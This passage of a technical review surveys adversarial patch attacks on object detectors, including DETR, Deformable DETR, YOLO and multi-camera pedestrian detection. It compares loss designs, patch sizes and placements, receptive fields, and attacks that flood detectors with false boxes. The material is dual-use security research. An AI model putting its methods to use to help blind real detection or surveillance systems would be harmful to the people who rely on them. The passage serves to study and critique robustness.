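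Almost all the damage from the attention patches therefore passes through a single token. In DETR, an image token can affect other encoder tokens and the decoder only through attention. The patch's changes to neighbouring tokens through the backbone cause very little harm, so it must reach objects elsewhere in the image through attention. A detector built only from convolutions has no equivalent route.

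The test replaces the token's whole feature vector, and therefore its query, key and value, so it can't show whether the patched token did harm by attracting too much attention or by contributing an extreme value at a normal level of attention. The patches made with the attention loss alone are more informative, because the optimiser worked only on the match between the key and the queries. They reduced R101 to 2.05 mAP, and restoring the token brought the score back to 50.71. Optimising for attention is evidently enough to make the detector fail, although the damage also depends on what the captured tokens then receive.

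The same numbers also serve as a control for occlusion, which the main experiment lacks. After the substitution, the patch still covers the same part of the image, but on three of the four models the score is within 1.4 points of the clean one, so covering that corner lowers the score only slightly. On R101, the remaining loss is 5.6 points for the 64-pixel patch but 0.9 for the 56-pixel patch.

We know less about the ordinary patches. Their effect is spread over many tokens, and we can't tell from the test whether those tokens disturb distant objects through attention or mainly nearby objects through the backbone. The scoring rule doesn't resolve this, because it excludes only boxes that lie mostly under the patch. A bus that fills the frame and has one corner under the patch still counts, so the patch was not strictly remote in every image. This matters little for the result on R101, since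 a detector can hardly fall to 2 mAP by losing only the objects that touch the top left corner.

### Four attacks on Deformable DETR

Deformable DETR has no shared key to capture, so Alam and colleagues attacked the sampling points, which they call pointers. They designed four attacks.

The inward pointer attack trains a patch to move the sampling points of all tokens toward chosen target locations. The outward pointer attack uses the same loss with the opposite sign to move the points away from those locations. Neither attack needs the correct labels or the detector's training loss. Both add a loss term that raises the logits of the sampled points.

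The standalone patch both draws the sampling points to itself and increases the detector's training loss, which Alam and colleagues call the model loss. The collaborative attack uses a separate patch for each task. A source patch moves the sampling points toward a target patch at another location, and the target patch increases the model loss. The source patch is meant to amplify the target patch's influence so that both can be small. Alam and colleagues suggest that an attacker could wear the source patch on a T-shirt and put the target patch on a bag or a tent, but they ran the attack only on digital images.

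The patches were trained on 360 COCO images and tested on 40. The same patch had to work on all the images, which is harder than optimizing one patch per image, as Attention-Fool does. The images measured 768 by 768 pixels and the patches between 12 and 48 pixels a side, so the largest patch covered 0.39% of the image. The collaborative attack used two smaller patches to keep the total area about the same.

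The standalone and collaborative attacks reduced AP to 0 even with the smaller patches. The two pure pointer attacks needed larger patches, and an older attention attack, based mainly on Attention-Fool, had little effect at any size. The supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (2025), the peer-reviewed version of this work, gives exact values for a related test with patches in several places. The test compared using a separate pattern for each place with using a single pattern for all of them, trained on the average of the gradients from each place.

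| Attack | Training goal | AP, separate patterns | AP, one shared pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inward pointer | move sampling points toward the target | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| Outward pointer | move sampling points away from the target | 6.6 | 11.6 |
| Standalone | move points to the patch and raise the model loss | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Collaborative | one patch moves points, the other raises the model loss | 0.4 | 0.2 |
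| Older attention attack | raise attention to the patch | 47.3 | 46.1 |

The test set had only 40 images, so the differences among the near-zero AP scores are not meaningful, and the difference between the inward and outward attacks may not be either. But sampling error cannot explain the fall from a clean AP of about 50 to 0.4.

The outward attack removed most of the score only by making the tokens read from the wrong places, without giving the patch any special share of the attention. This matches the earlier result that spreading DETR's attention evenly also ruins detection.

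The logit term probably contributes little to either pointer attack. It rewards raising every sampled point's logit equally, and adding the same amount to all of a query's logits leaves the softmax unchanged. Most of the damage from these two attacks therefore probably comes from moving the points.

With patches of 12×12 pixels, using four source patches instead of one lowered AP further, as did using four target patches instead of one. Adding target patches strengthens the attack because the average sampling point then has a shorter distance to move, as Alam and colleagues also explain. Adding attention layers to the detector made it harder to attack.

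Attention-Fool restricts the colours in the patch to values that an image can hold, but Alam and colleagues add their pattern to the image without limiting the size of the added noise, and they describe no step that brings the resulting pixels back into the valid range. If the pixels did leave that range, the patches could produce larger activations than any printed pattern. This could partly explain why a patch as small as 12 by 12 pixels, 0.02% of the image, can wipe out detection across the whole picture.

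### Was the older attack a fair comparison?

Alam and colleagues conclude that attacks on dot-product attention do not carry over to deformable attention. The mathematics in the previous section is consistent with this, and Lovisotto and colleagues expected other attention mechanisms to be less affected by the weakness they had found. But the experiment behind the conclusion may have used a weak version of the older attack.

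Alam and colleagues say their baseline draws mainly on Attention-Fool and partly on Patch-Fool, a patch attack on image classifiers. They describe the baseline with a single loss, the average attention weight that all queries give to one target key, summed over the layers. The strongest version of Attention-Fool also includes the ordinary loss on the detector's output. With a 64-pixel patch on DETR DC5-R101, adding this loss to the attention loss lowered mAP from 10.18 to 4.19.

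The formula also uses the attention weights after the softmax, whereas Attention-Fool uses the logits to avoid small gradients. When Lovisotto and colleagues tested the classifier ViT-B, Patch-Fool's loss on the weights reduced accuracy to 17.5%, while combining the ordinary loss with the loss on the logits reduced it to 0.1%. If Alam and colleagues implemented the formula as written, their baseline lacked both features that made Attention-Fool strong.

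Comparing the older attack with the inward pointer attack is fairer, because neither uses the model loss. In the test above, the older attack left Deformable DETR with 47.3 AP, and the inward attack left it with 15.6. This is reasonable evidence that moving the sampling points works better on this model than trying to draw attention to one location.

The effect of the pointer losses is harder to isolate in the standalone and collaborative attacks because these also use the model loss. The published comparisons on Deformable DETR do not include a patch trained on the model loss alone. On DETR, such patches reduced DC5-R50 from 54.25 to 17.67 mAP. A similar patch might do much of the damage on Deformable DETR too. If so, the lack of a model loss would explain the older attack's failure better than deformable attention would.

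A whole-image test in the supplement gives another reason to doubt the strength of the comparison attacks. With changes to each colour value limited to 8/255, 16/255 or 32/255, AP stayed at 50.0, and it was still 17.1 at a limit of 255/255. On the usual scale, that last limit lets an attacker paint the entire image grey, which would remove every detection, so the optimisation must have been far from the best possible. The supplement mentions that the images were standardised, and if the limits apply to the standardised values, 255/255 corresponds to only about 58 of 255 brightness levels and 32/255 to about 7. The attack looks weak even then, because Jayasundara and colleagues changed pixels by at most 8 levels and reduced DINO, which also uses deformable attention, from 49.2 to 4.18 mAP with a ResNet-50 backbone. This is only a rough check, since the detectors differ and they fitted each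 perturbation to one image.

### Seven cameras in one scene

Alam and colleagues also attacked MVDeTr, which locates pedestrians by combining several camera views. They used the Wildtrack dataset, in which seven fixed cameras film the same place. MVDeTr extracts convolutional features from each view and projects them onto a shared ground map. A deformable transformer then lets each map position sample features from all seven views. MVDeTr outputs a heat map of where people are standing, so it differs considerably from Deformable DETR even though both use deformable attention.

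The measure is multi-object detection accuracy (MODA), which is 1 minus the ratio of errors (missed people plus false detections) to people present. In the following test, the total number of attacked pixels stayed roughly constant as the attacker gained access to more cameras. With seven cameras, each view contained either one standalone patch of 46 by 46 pixels or a pair of collaborative patches of 32 by 32 pixels each, either way about 0.2% of a 1280 by 720 image. With one camera, the standalone patch measured 120 by 120 pixels.

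| MODA (%) by number of attacked cameras | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone patches | 72.6 | 68.6 | 61.5 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Collaborative patches | 63.7 | 51.5 | 24.1 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Spreading the same number of pixels over more cameras made both attacks much stronger. The standalone attack weakened the detector most abruptly when it went from three cameras to four, which made the attacked views the majority. Before that, the clean views may have compensated for the attacked ones.

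Collaborative patches did better than standalone ones throughout, but this comparison also changes the number of patches, which itself affects the result. In a test that better separates the roles of source and target patches, Alam and colleagues put target patches in all seven views, then added source patches one view at a time. MODA was 21.4% with one source patch, 20.7% with two, 9.3% with three and 0 with four. The source patches have no model loss of their own, so this decline is the paper's best evidence that redirecting the sampling points adds to the damage. However, the series omits the case with seven target patches and no source patch, which would have shown the effect of the model loss alone.

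In another test, with only three cameras, the older attention attack left MODA at about 88% for patches of 23, 46 and 92 pixels a side, while the collaborative attack left it between 26.6% and 45.8%. The same doubts about the older attack apply here.

A detector can score a MODA of 0 even if it finds everyone. In a scene with ten people, for example, ten correct detections and ten false ones give that score. The supplement describes both missing boxes and boxes in random places after the attack on MVDeTr, whereas on Deformable DETR the boxes most often disappeared. The training and test frames come from the same cameras in the same place, so the experiment doesn't show that the patches would work in a new scene.

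### Newer detectors

DETR and the original Deformable DETR both date from 2020. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published white-box patch attack on DINO, RT-DETR or Roboflow's real-time detector RF-DETR. Jayasundara and colleagues (August 2026) review attacks on attention in detectors and list patch attacks for DETR and for deformable attention, but their only example for deformable attention is the work of Alam and colleagues. White-box studies that include DINO change the whole image, as in Jayasundara and colleagues' own experiments and the earlier *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025). *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) likewise covers several DETR variants and treats patch attacks as a separate kind of threat.

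Other recent patch studies are related but don't fill the gap. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) includes the transformer detector YOLOS, but its attacker has access only to the detector's scores, not its gradients. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested patches from convolutional detectors on ViT classifiers and named RF-DETR as a model for future tests. The imbalance is particularly clear in aerial imagery. *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection*, a review from September 2026, found 26 papers that used a specific detector, of which 21 used YOLO models and four used transformer-based or set-prediction detectors.

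The attacks described above could be adapted to the newer models. RT-DETR applies dense attention to its coarsest feature map, so an attacker could compute Attention-Fool's loss there directly. DINO's encoder uses deformable attention, so attacking it would require the pointer losses. It is unknown whether either attack would work as well as on the older detectors, because the newer ones also differ in training and in how they choose their object queries.

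*Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* presents the most recent white-box patch method for this family, which trains an on-object patch with gradients from the original DETR. Its encoder loss strengthens attention only between the patch and the tokens inside the same object's box, rather than trying to attract attention from the entire image. The rationale is that these tokens have similar features, so one patch can match them more easily. During training, the patch moves to random positions within the box.

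The method also attacks the decoder, which Attention-Fool did not do in its tests on DETR. After each cross-attention step, the decoder adds information from the image to an object query's existing content. The attacker cannot directly change that existing content because the initial queries are fixed after training. The loss therefore divides the combined output into contributions from the query itself, ordinary image tokens and the tokens under the patch, and it reduces the first two to give the patch more influence. This aim differs from Attention-Fool's, and because the patch lies on its target, success would provide little evidence about whether a remote patch can do the same.

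Neither Lovisotto and colleagues nor Alam and colleagues ran their patch attacks on a convolutional detector. The only convolutional model Lovisotto and colleagues attacked was a ResNet-50 image classifier. The attention loss does not apply to a Faster R-CNN with a convolutional backbone, but an attacker could optimise the ordinary loss on one, with the same 64-pixel patch in the same corner. Without that result, we cannot say whether a convolutional detector would lose more or less mAP than DETR-R50, which fell from 53.00 to 34.91 under the ordinary patch.

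## Experiments that vary where the patch is placed

Convolutional detectors can also miss objects that lie far from a patch. In 2018, Liu and colleagues designed DPatch to disable Faster R-CNN and YOLO when placed in the top left corner of the image. The default patch was 40 by 40 pixels, and the test images came from Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes.

The patch was trained as if it were the only object in the picture. The ground-truth box was the outline of the patch, labelled either with a chosen class such as "bike" or with 0 if the patch only had to disable the detector. The optimisation therefore favoured pixels that made the detector find the patch and ignore the rest of the scene.

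The patch with label 0 reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone from 75.10 to 2.90. The result for YOLO, which scored 65.7 without a patch, is less clear because the results table gives an mAP of 0 while its scores for the 20 classes average 3.4.

Liu and colleagues trained two 20-pixel "bike" patches against Faster R-CNN, one always in the corner and the other moved to a random place at every training step. The detector's mAP fell to 25.14 with the fixed patch and 25.51 with the moving one, and no class differed by more than one point. The researchers concluded that the patch's location has no influence. However, each patch was apparently tested with the same kind of placement used in training. The result suggests that an attacker can train a patch for any place, but it doesn't show that a trained patch keeps working after it is moved.

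### Blinding YOLOv3 from anywhere in the image

Lee and Kolter, in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, instead trained a patch to maximise YOLOv3's loss on the real objects, with no target box for the patch itself. They explain the advantage by how YOLO's grid affects the loss. If the patch is the only target, it falls in a single cell, and that cell dominates the loss. The optimiser can then reduce the loss by making the patch recognisable, while the detector still finds everything else. If the real boxes are the targets, every cell that overlaps an object contributes, and the loss rises most when the detector misses all the objects.

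DPatch and a newer patch with a different training goal were compared on COCO images of 416 by 416 pixels, where YOLOv3 had an AP50 of 55.4 without a patch. With a 120-pixel patch fixed in the corner and no limit on its colours, DPatch lowered AP50 to 9.21 and the newer patch lowered it to 0.25. In a more realistic test, the colours stayed within the valid range and the patch appeared at random places, 80 to 120 pixels wide, with small rotations and varying brightness. AP50 was then 39.6 with DPatch and 13.8 with the newer patch. The second test changed both the colour limit and the placement, so we can't tell how much each change weakened the patches.

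A randomly placed patch of this size also covers some objects. Lee and Kolter report no score for a meaningless pattern, but they describe DPatch with valid colours as only marginally better than a random image. Covering and distraction could therefore account for up to about 15 of the 41.6 points that their own patch removed.

False detections probably also account for some of the loss. The finished patch contains zebra-like stripes, and the zebra class had the lowest score under attack, 1.27. YOLOv3 may have reported zebras at the patch and ranked these false detections above the real zebras.

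Lee and Kolter's patch for YOLOv3, a square 80 to 120 pixels wide, fills 3.7% to 8.3% of a 416 × 416 pixel image. That is about 6 to 13 times the share that Lovisotto and colleagues used in their corner attack on DETR. But Lovisotto and colleagues optimized a separate patch for each image, while Lee and Kolter used one universal patch, so the difference in size doesn't show that DETR is easier to fool.

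### How far a patch reaches through convolutions

In both studies, the candidate boxes gathered on the patch. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, YOLO's candidates were spread all over the grid without a patch but concentrated in the two cells at the corner when one was added. Faster R-CNN's proposals also shifted towards the patch. Lee and Kolter plotted YOLOv3's confidence scores before NMS and found that their patch attracted most of the candidates.

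A high-scoring box at the patch can't remove a distant pedestrian's box by itself, because NMS deletes only overlapping boxes. Lee and Kolter found that YOLOv3 often detected DPatch with high confidence and still detected the other objects. In Faster R-CNN, proposals at the patch can crowd out some others, since only about 300 go on to the second stage, but NMS limits this by thinning out the proposals around the patch. For the detector to miss a distant object, the features at that object generally have to change. In a convolutional network, they can change only if the patch lies inside their receptive field.

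The size of that field follows from the widths and strides of the layers. A stride is the number of positions by which a filter moves between one output and the next. With $k_l$ for the filter width of layer $l$ and $s_i$ for the stride of layer $i$, the receptive field is

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i<l} s_i$$

The product converts a step in a deep layer into pixels of the original image. ResNet-50 begins with a filter 7 pixels wide and a pooling layer 3 positions wide. Four stages follow, with 3, 4, 6 and 3 filters of width 3, at steps of 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. This gives

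$$r = 1 + 6 + 4 + 3 \cdot 8 + 4 \cdot 16 + 6 \cdot 32 + 3 \cdot 64 = 483$$

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) presents such derivations, along with a software library that does the calculation. The library's documentation lists the same 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. Some implementations of ResNet-50 place the strides slightly differently, which reduces the receptive field to 427 pixels.

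In an image of 800 by 1,066 pixels, a 64-pixel patch centred 80 pixels from the left and top edges, as in the attack on DETR, ends 112 pixels from each of those edges. A unit at the end of ResNet-50 receives information from 241 pixels on either side of its centre, so the patch can affect only units centred within the first 353 pixels in each direction, or 121 of the 850 positions on the feature map. A detection head extends this reach by 32 pixels for each further filter of width 3 on this map. The patch cannot change the features of a pedestrian whose box begins 500 pixels from the left edge.

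| Share of positions that a 64-pixel patch can affect | Patch near the corner | Patch in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 35% |
| ResNet-101 | 46% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 followed by one dense attention layer | 100% | 100% |

One layer of DETR's encoder removes the limit, because each of the 850 tokens can draw on every other.

These figures also help explain why remote patches worked so well on convolutional detectors. Liu and colleagues tested patch position on a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101, which has a very wide receptive field. For Darknet-53, the backbone of YOLOv3, the formula gives a receptive field of 725 pixels, much wider than the 416-pixel images. A unit in the middle can therefore receive information from the whole image, and a unit at the edge can receive it from most of the image.

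Not all pixels in the field affect the output equally. In a stack of two filters of width 3, the output depends on five pixels. The middle pixel reaches it by three paths, its neighbours by two and the outermost pixels by one. Over dozens of layers this difference becomes extreme. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that influence follows a bell curve across the field and that pixels have real influence in only a fraction of the theoretical field. An attacker can partly compensate with extreme pixel values or a larger patch, but the patch's influence should still fade well before the theoretical limit.

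### Moving a finished patch on YOLO

Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, tested how the placement of a patch during training affects what it can do later. They trained universal patches of 100 by 100 pixels, or 5.78% of the image, to lower YOLOv3's objectness scores. Then they counted the objects that the detector still reported and compared this with the count for a plain white patch in the same place:

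$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{n_i^{\text{patch}}}{n_i^{\text{white}}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of images. The white patch covers the same objects, so the formula leaves out the effect of covering. It counts every reported object, including false ones, and a patch that hides three real objects but creates three false ones gets a success rate of zero.

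A patch trained only in the centre of the image reached a success rate of 95% there, but shifting it by even a single pixel lowered the rate to about 18%. A patch trained at random positions reached 72.1%, or 73.5% if its position also varied among the images of each training batch. Training in a window that grew gradually from the centre gave 68.3% without this variation within batches and 69.2% with it. Runs that differed only in their random seed varied by up to 3.75 points, so the benefit of varying the position within a batch may be due to chance, but the gap between 18% and 72% can't be.

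The effect of a one-pixel shift is surprising for a detector that finds people wherever they stand. YOLOv3 processes the image on grids with steps of 8, 16 and 32 pixels, so a shift changes how the patch lines up with them. A patch trained in a fixed position can depend on one alignment. Lovisotto and colleagues always centred the corner patches for DETR on the same token and never shifted them after training, so those patches might be just as fragile.

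Patch size also affected the success rate. In a test on eight images, the rate never exceeded 50% for patches less than 60 pixels wide, about 2% of the image, but it exceeded 90% for the 100-pixel patch.

None of the patches that Pavlitskaya and colleagues printed lowered a detection's confidence below the threshold. The researchers then added colour changes, rotations of up to 15 degrees and patch sizes from 60 to 120 pixels to the training. With these changes, the average success rate was 56.1% for random placement and 35.8% for the growing window.

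In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh measured how far a patch can be from its target. For YOLOv3, they used Lee and Kolter's method to make a "global" patch, which should work anywhere in the scene. For YOLOv5, they used another method to make a "local" patch, which has to overlap its target. They printed the patches on ordinary paper and set up an indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They published results only for the global patch.

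For the distance test, they digitally pasted the global patch at many positions and recorded YOLOv3's confidence in the tennis racket. The patch stopped working when the gap between its edge and the racket's box reached about 400 pixels. Their main camera recorded frames 1,280 pixels wide. If YOLOv3 shrank these to a width of 416 pixels, the size for which Lee and Kolter trained their patch, the gap would be about 130 pixels in the detector's input. The backbone's theoretical receptive field extends 362 pixels from the centre of a unit, so the effect would have ended at roughly a third of the possible distance, as the work on effective receptive fields suggests.

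The 400-pixel figure applies to one object in one scene. The racket was also difficult to hide and often needed a larger or closer patch. Schack and colleagues suspect this is because rackets are rare in COCO, which has about 5,000 examples of them and more than 250,000 of people. They also moved the printed patch and again found that it worked better near its target. This matches Lee and Kolter's webcam demonstration, where a printed patch at the side of the scene had to be larger to hide distant objects and failed on objects that YOLOv3 detected with high confidence.

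Other physical conditions also limited the global patch. It still worked when tilted away from the camera by about 40 degrees, but failed when rotated by more than about 20 degrees in the image plane. Overexposure cancelled its effect completely, while the same change in brightness applied digitally made no difference. In one comparison, YOLOv3 scored an mAP of 0.40 (on a scale from 0 to 1) under a coloured lamp and 0.14 when the coloured light was imitated digitally. Digital position tests may therefore overstate how well a printed patch works in the same position.

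*Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* criticizes the physical evidence more broadly, arguing that no published attack had combined strong contextual effects with robustness to lighting and geometry in a realistic physical test where the attacker lacked full access to the detector.

### Corner and centre in image classifiers

For transformers, the clearest comparison of two patch positions comes from image classifiers, which give the whole picture one label and draw no boxes. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, first in the top left corner and then in the centre. They optimised a new patch for each image at each position, so the comparison shows how vulnerable each position is but doesn't test the effect of moving a finished patch.

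The table gives the percentage of images that each model still classified correctly. All the attacks in it use the ordinary classification loss, so the comparison between ResNet-50 and the transformers is fair. The models marked 384 take larger images, in which the patch covers 0.17% of the area instead of 0.5%.

| Model | No patch | Corner | Centre | Corner, with momentum | Centre, with momentum |
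|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 80.6 | 55.1 | 41.5 | 49.0 | 31.1 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 31.2 | 28.9 | 13.2 | 11.1 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 44.2 | 16.8 | 20.9 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 41.7 | 42.3 |

Under the stronger attack, ResNet-50 dropped another 17.9 points, from 49.0% to 31.1%, when the patch was moved to the centre. The ViT models changed by no more than 2.3 points. The DeiT models, which share ViT's architecture but are trained differently, became slightly harder to fool from the centre, by up to 8.2 points. When the attack also included the loss on attention, the largest change was on DeiT-B-384, where the central patch was again weaker, by 14.0 points.

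Part of this stability is a floor effect. Two smaller transformers, ViT-T and DeiT-T, had almost no accuracy left under the stronger attacks at either position, so a better position could hardly lower it further. ViT-B-384 is more informative because its accuracy still had room to fall under the weaker attack, yet it barely differed between the two positions (31.2% and 28.9%).

The effective receptive field can explain why ResNet-50 was different, because a central patch strongly influences more units than a patch at the edge. These images are only 224 pixels wide, so every unit in the last layer can receive information from either position, and the theoretical receptive field therefore can't explain the difference. Photographs also tend to show their main subject in the middle, where even a small patch covers or touches it. But this should have made the transformers more vulnerable in the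 centre too, and mostly it did not.

These results apply only partly to detectors. A classifier combines evidence from the whole image, so the patch's position in the frame matters. Because a detector makes a separate prediction for each object, the patch's distance from that object matters instead. A central patch might do more damage than one in a corner just because more objects are near it. The Faster R-CNN and YOLO experiments did not separate the effect of position in the frame from the effect of distance to the object, and neither did the attack on DETR, which used only one position.

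Lovisotto and colleagues also cite a study by Gu, Tresp and Qin in which a patch made for a vision transformer kept working at other positions in the image. They note that other attacks search for an effective position, such as the token that draws the most attention in the clean image, and that such a search could be combined with their own loss. An attacker who chose the position for each image could probably lower DETR's score further than the fixed corner patch did.

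### Distance in DETR-style detectors

Deformable DETR is the only DETR-style detector in these experiments for which researchers varied the patch placement. Alam and colleagues ran all four of their sampling-point attacks with several patches, either spaced evenly over the image or placed at random. Even spacing worked better, which they attribute to equal access to the patches, since no part of the image is then far from one.

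Shorter distances also explained why additional target patches strengthened these attacks. In a square image 768 pixels on a side, the average distance from a pixel to a single target in the centre is about 294 pixels. With four targets, one in the middle of each quarter, the average distance to the nearest target falls to about 147 pixels.

In the placement test, Alam and colleagues prevented source and target patches from overlapping in the even layout but describe no such step for the random one, so some random layouts may have had fewer attacked pixels. The test set also contained only 40 images. The experiment compares layouts of several patches, so it does not show how a single patch's effect changes with its distance from an object.

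The evidence on DETR itself seems to conflict. Patches in one corner of the image reduced a DETR with ResNet-101 to about 2 mAP. But in the attention maps from *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, a patch trained to attract attention from everywhere attracted it mainly from nearby. Even without a patch, attention in those maps falls with distance from the query's location and is higher among tokens of the same object.

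The two results may differ because they involve different kinds of patch. Each corner patch was per-image, so its key had to match only the queries of one scene. A universal patch has to match the queries of many scenes, and its training may find a common direction only for tokens with similar features, which are often close together. The patches in *Localized Query Attack* were universal, trained on the Inria pedestrian photographs, but it is unclear whether the one in the attention map was too.

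On other detectors, universal patches have affected detections beyond their surroundings. Lee and Kolter's patch did so, and those of Alam and colleagues removed nearly all detections from Deformable DETR. Neither attack depends on a shared attention key, however, so a universal patch could still have trouble attracting attention from across a whole image in DETR.

Training a patch at random positions also makes it less effective. Pavlitskaya and colleagues' patches were all universal, but the one trained for a fixed position reached 95%, compared with 73.5% for the best one trained at random positions. The DETR corner patches had an easier task on both counts, since each had to work on only one image and in one position. Their loss also acted on the attention logits, whereas Patch-Fool, an attack from about the same time, used the attention weights after the softmax. Any of these differences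 could make a patch's influence look more local.

The two findings may be compatible, because a patch can change attention most nearby and still change it enough elsewhere to hide distant objects. The attention map also shows only one example, without numbers. If the map averages DETR's eight attention heads, a patch that dominated a single head would show up only faintly.

A result in *Localized Query Attack* also suggests that the patch's effect reaches widely. With a Patch-Fool patch on the object, the average gain in attention on object tokens was only 1.3 times the average gain on background tokens. A strictly local effect should have produced a higher ratio, although some background tokens also lie close to the patch.

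A direct test would optimise patches for single images and for many images at once, using the same DETR and the same loss, with the patch position fixed in both cases. Plotting each token's attention to the patch against its distance from the patch would then show whether universal patches have a shorter reach.

None of these experiments moved one patch across the image on both a convolutional and a DETR-style detector. The missing corner-patch test for Faster R-CNN could fill this gap too if it covered several positions. An experimenter would record which objects DETR and a Faster R-CNN with the same ResNet-50 backbone miss at each distance from the patch, with a plain grey patch as the control. If the receptive field limits how far the patch's effect reaches, Faster R-CNN should lose only objects whose boxes begin within roughly 300 pixels of the patch, while DETR could lose objects at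 any distance.

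## Experiments that try to create false detections

Most of the attacks described so far were meant to hide objects. Attackers can also create false detections, up to a number that depends on the detector's design.

### The ceiling on false boxes

An attacker creates a false detection in YOLOv3 by raising the confidence of one of its 10,647 candidate boxes above the detector's threshold and keeping non-maximum suppression (NMS) from deleting that box. In DETR, the attacker must make one of the 100 object queries give some class a higher probability than "no object". DETR has no NMS to evade, but it is trained to avoid duplicate detections, which may make it harder to create a second false box in the same place.

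A detector that can output at most $Q$ boxes and reports $m$ real objects correctly can add at most $Q - m$ false ones, so the false share of its output is at most $1 - m/Q$. The table uses $m = 7$, roughly the average number of objects in a COCO image, and counts one class per box.

| Detector | Places for boxes | Most false boxes beside 7 correct ones | Highest false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, 416-pixel input | 10,647 | 10,640 | 99.93% |
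| YOLOv10 and YOLO26, 640-pixel input | 8,400 | 8,393 | 99.92% |
| DINO | 900 | 893 | 99.2% |
| Deformable DETR, RT-DETR | 300 | 293 | 97.7% |
| DETR | 100 | 93 | 93.0% |

Software often lowers these limits. The standard code for Deformable DETR keeps only the 100 highest scores per image, and the code for DINO keeps 300.

The limit on how many objects a detector can report has little effect on how far false detections can lower mAP. If a test set contains four people and $F$ false "person" boxes outrank every correct detection, the AP for that class is at most $4/(4+F)$. On a scale from 0 to 100, the maximum is 10 with 36 false boxes, 4 with 96, and 0.04 with 10,643. DETR's 100 queries are therefore enough to ruin the score, even though YOLOv3 could report a hundred times as many false objects.

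For a patch, the location of the false boxes also matters. A patch 100 pixels wide covers 5.78% of YOLOv3's input and lies over the grid cells of about 615 candidates. It influences the other candidates more weakly, through their receptive fields. DETR's queries are not tied to fixed cells, so any query that attends to the tokens under the patch could produce a false box there. Because attention carries information across the image, a false box could in principle also appear far from the patch.

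### Attacks that flood NMS

Some attacks on convolutional detectors exploit non-maximum suppression (NMS). *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) shrinks the predicted boxes until they overlap too little for NMS to delete them. Two equal squares of width $w$, shifted sideways by $d$ pixels, have an IoU of $(w-d)/(w+d)$. Neighbouring cells on YOLOv3's finest grid are 8 pixels apart, so two 100-pixel boxes centred on them have an IoU of 0.85. At a threshold of 0.5, NMS would delete one of these boxes, but it would keep both if they were less than 24 pixels wide.

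Wang and colleagues report a false positive rate of 99.9% and an mAP of 0, and also demonstrate the attack with printed posters. If their rate is the share of output boxes that are false, DETR could reach it only by missing every real object, since one correct box among its 100 would lower the rate to 99%.

Other attacks use false boxes to slow the detector down. *Phantom Sponges* (2022) describes a single perturbation, used on all images, that adds phantom objects to YOLO's output while preserving the original detections. *Overload* (2023) reports that the running time of NMS depends mainly on how many boxes enter it. With $n$ boxes, NMS may have to compare $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 1,225 for 50 boxes and about 57 million for all 10,647.

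The practical threat is uncertain. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of attacks making inference take up to ten times as long, but also a re-evaluation by Monteuuis, Chen and Petit in which several such attacks lost most of their effect on other hardware and model formats.

These delay attacks do not work on a detector without NMS, because the step they exploit is missing. DETR processes the same 100 queries whether the street is empty or crowded. Its one-to-one matching also takes a lot of computation for large sets, but *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes that DETR normally performs it only during training, so an attacker cannot slow it down at test time. The survey leaves open whether attackers could slow such detectors in other ways.

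*Can't Slow me Down* (2024) measured running time directly in an appendix. The experimenters tiled copies of a single-object picture into grids with up to 100 objects and ran DETR and RT-DETR 100 times on a desktop graphics card and a small embedded computer. The running time barely changed with the number of objects. This confirms that the workload is fixed, but because the images were clean, it doesn't show how many false boxes an attack can create.

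### Counting the boxes in a flood

Gu and colleagues attacked three detectors that don't use NMS and counted the resulting boxes. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 score a dense grid of candidates, while RT-DETR uses object queries. The attack targeted the tracker, the program that links detections from one video frame to the next, because its work still grows with the number of boxes it receives.

The researchers trained one perturbation for each detector, which could change every pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. They then applied each one to 593 frames from KITTI, a collection of driving videos, and counted the boxes the detector predicted with a confidence above 0.25.

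| Detector | Boxes per frame, clean | Boxes per frame, attacked | Share of places used under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26-n | 6.0 | 9.1 | 0.1% |
| YOLOv10-n | 5.9 | 14.2 | 0.2% |
| RT-DETR-l | 22.8 | 65.4 | 21.8% |

RT-DETR gained the most boxes despite having the lowest limit on how many it can output. The running time of all three detectors stayed within 1% of normal, but RT-DETR's boxes made the tracker take 2.22 times as long. Gu and colleagues attribute RT-DETR's relative resistance in sparse scenes to its limited number of queries. However, it used only about a fifth of its queries even in the dense frames, so the limit itself is very unlikely to explain the resistance.

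The way the YOLO attack counted boxes may explain some of the resistance. For the YOLO models, Gu and colleagues maximised a smooth approximation to the number of boxes above the threshold,

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{1 + e^{-50(c_i - 0.25)}}$$

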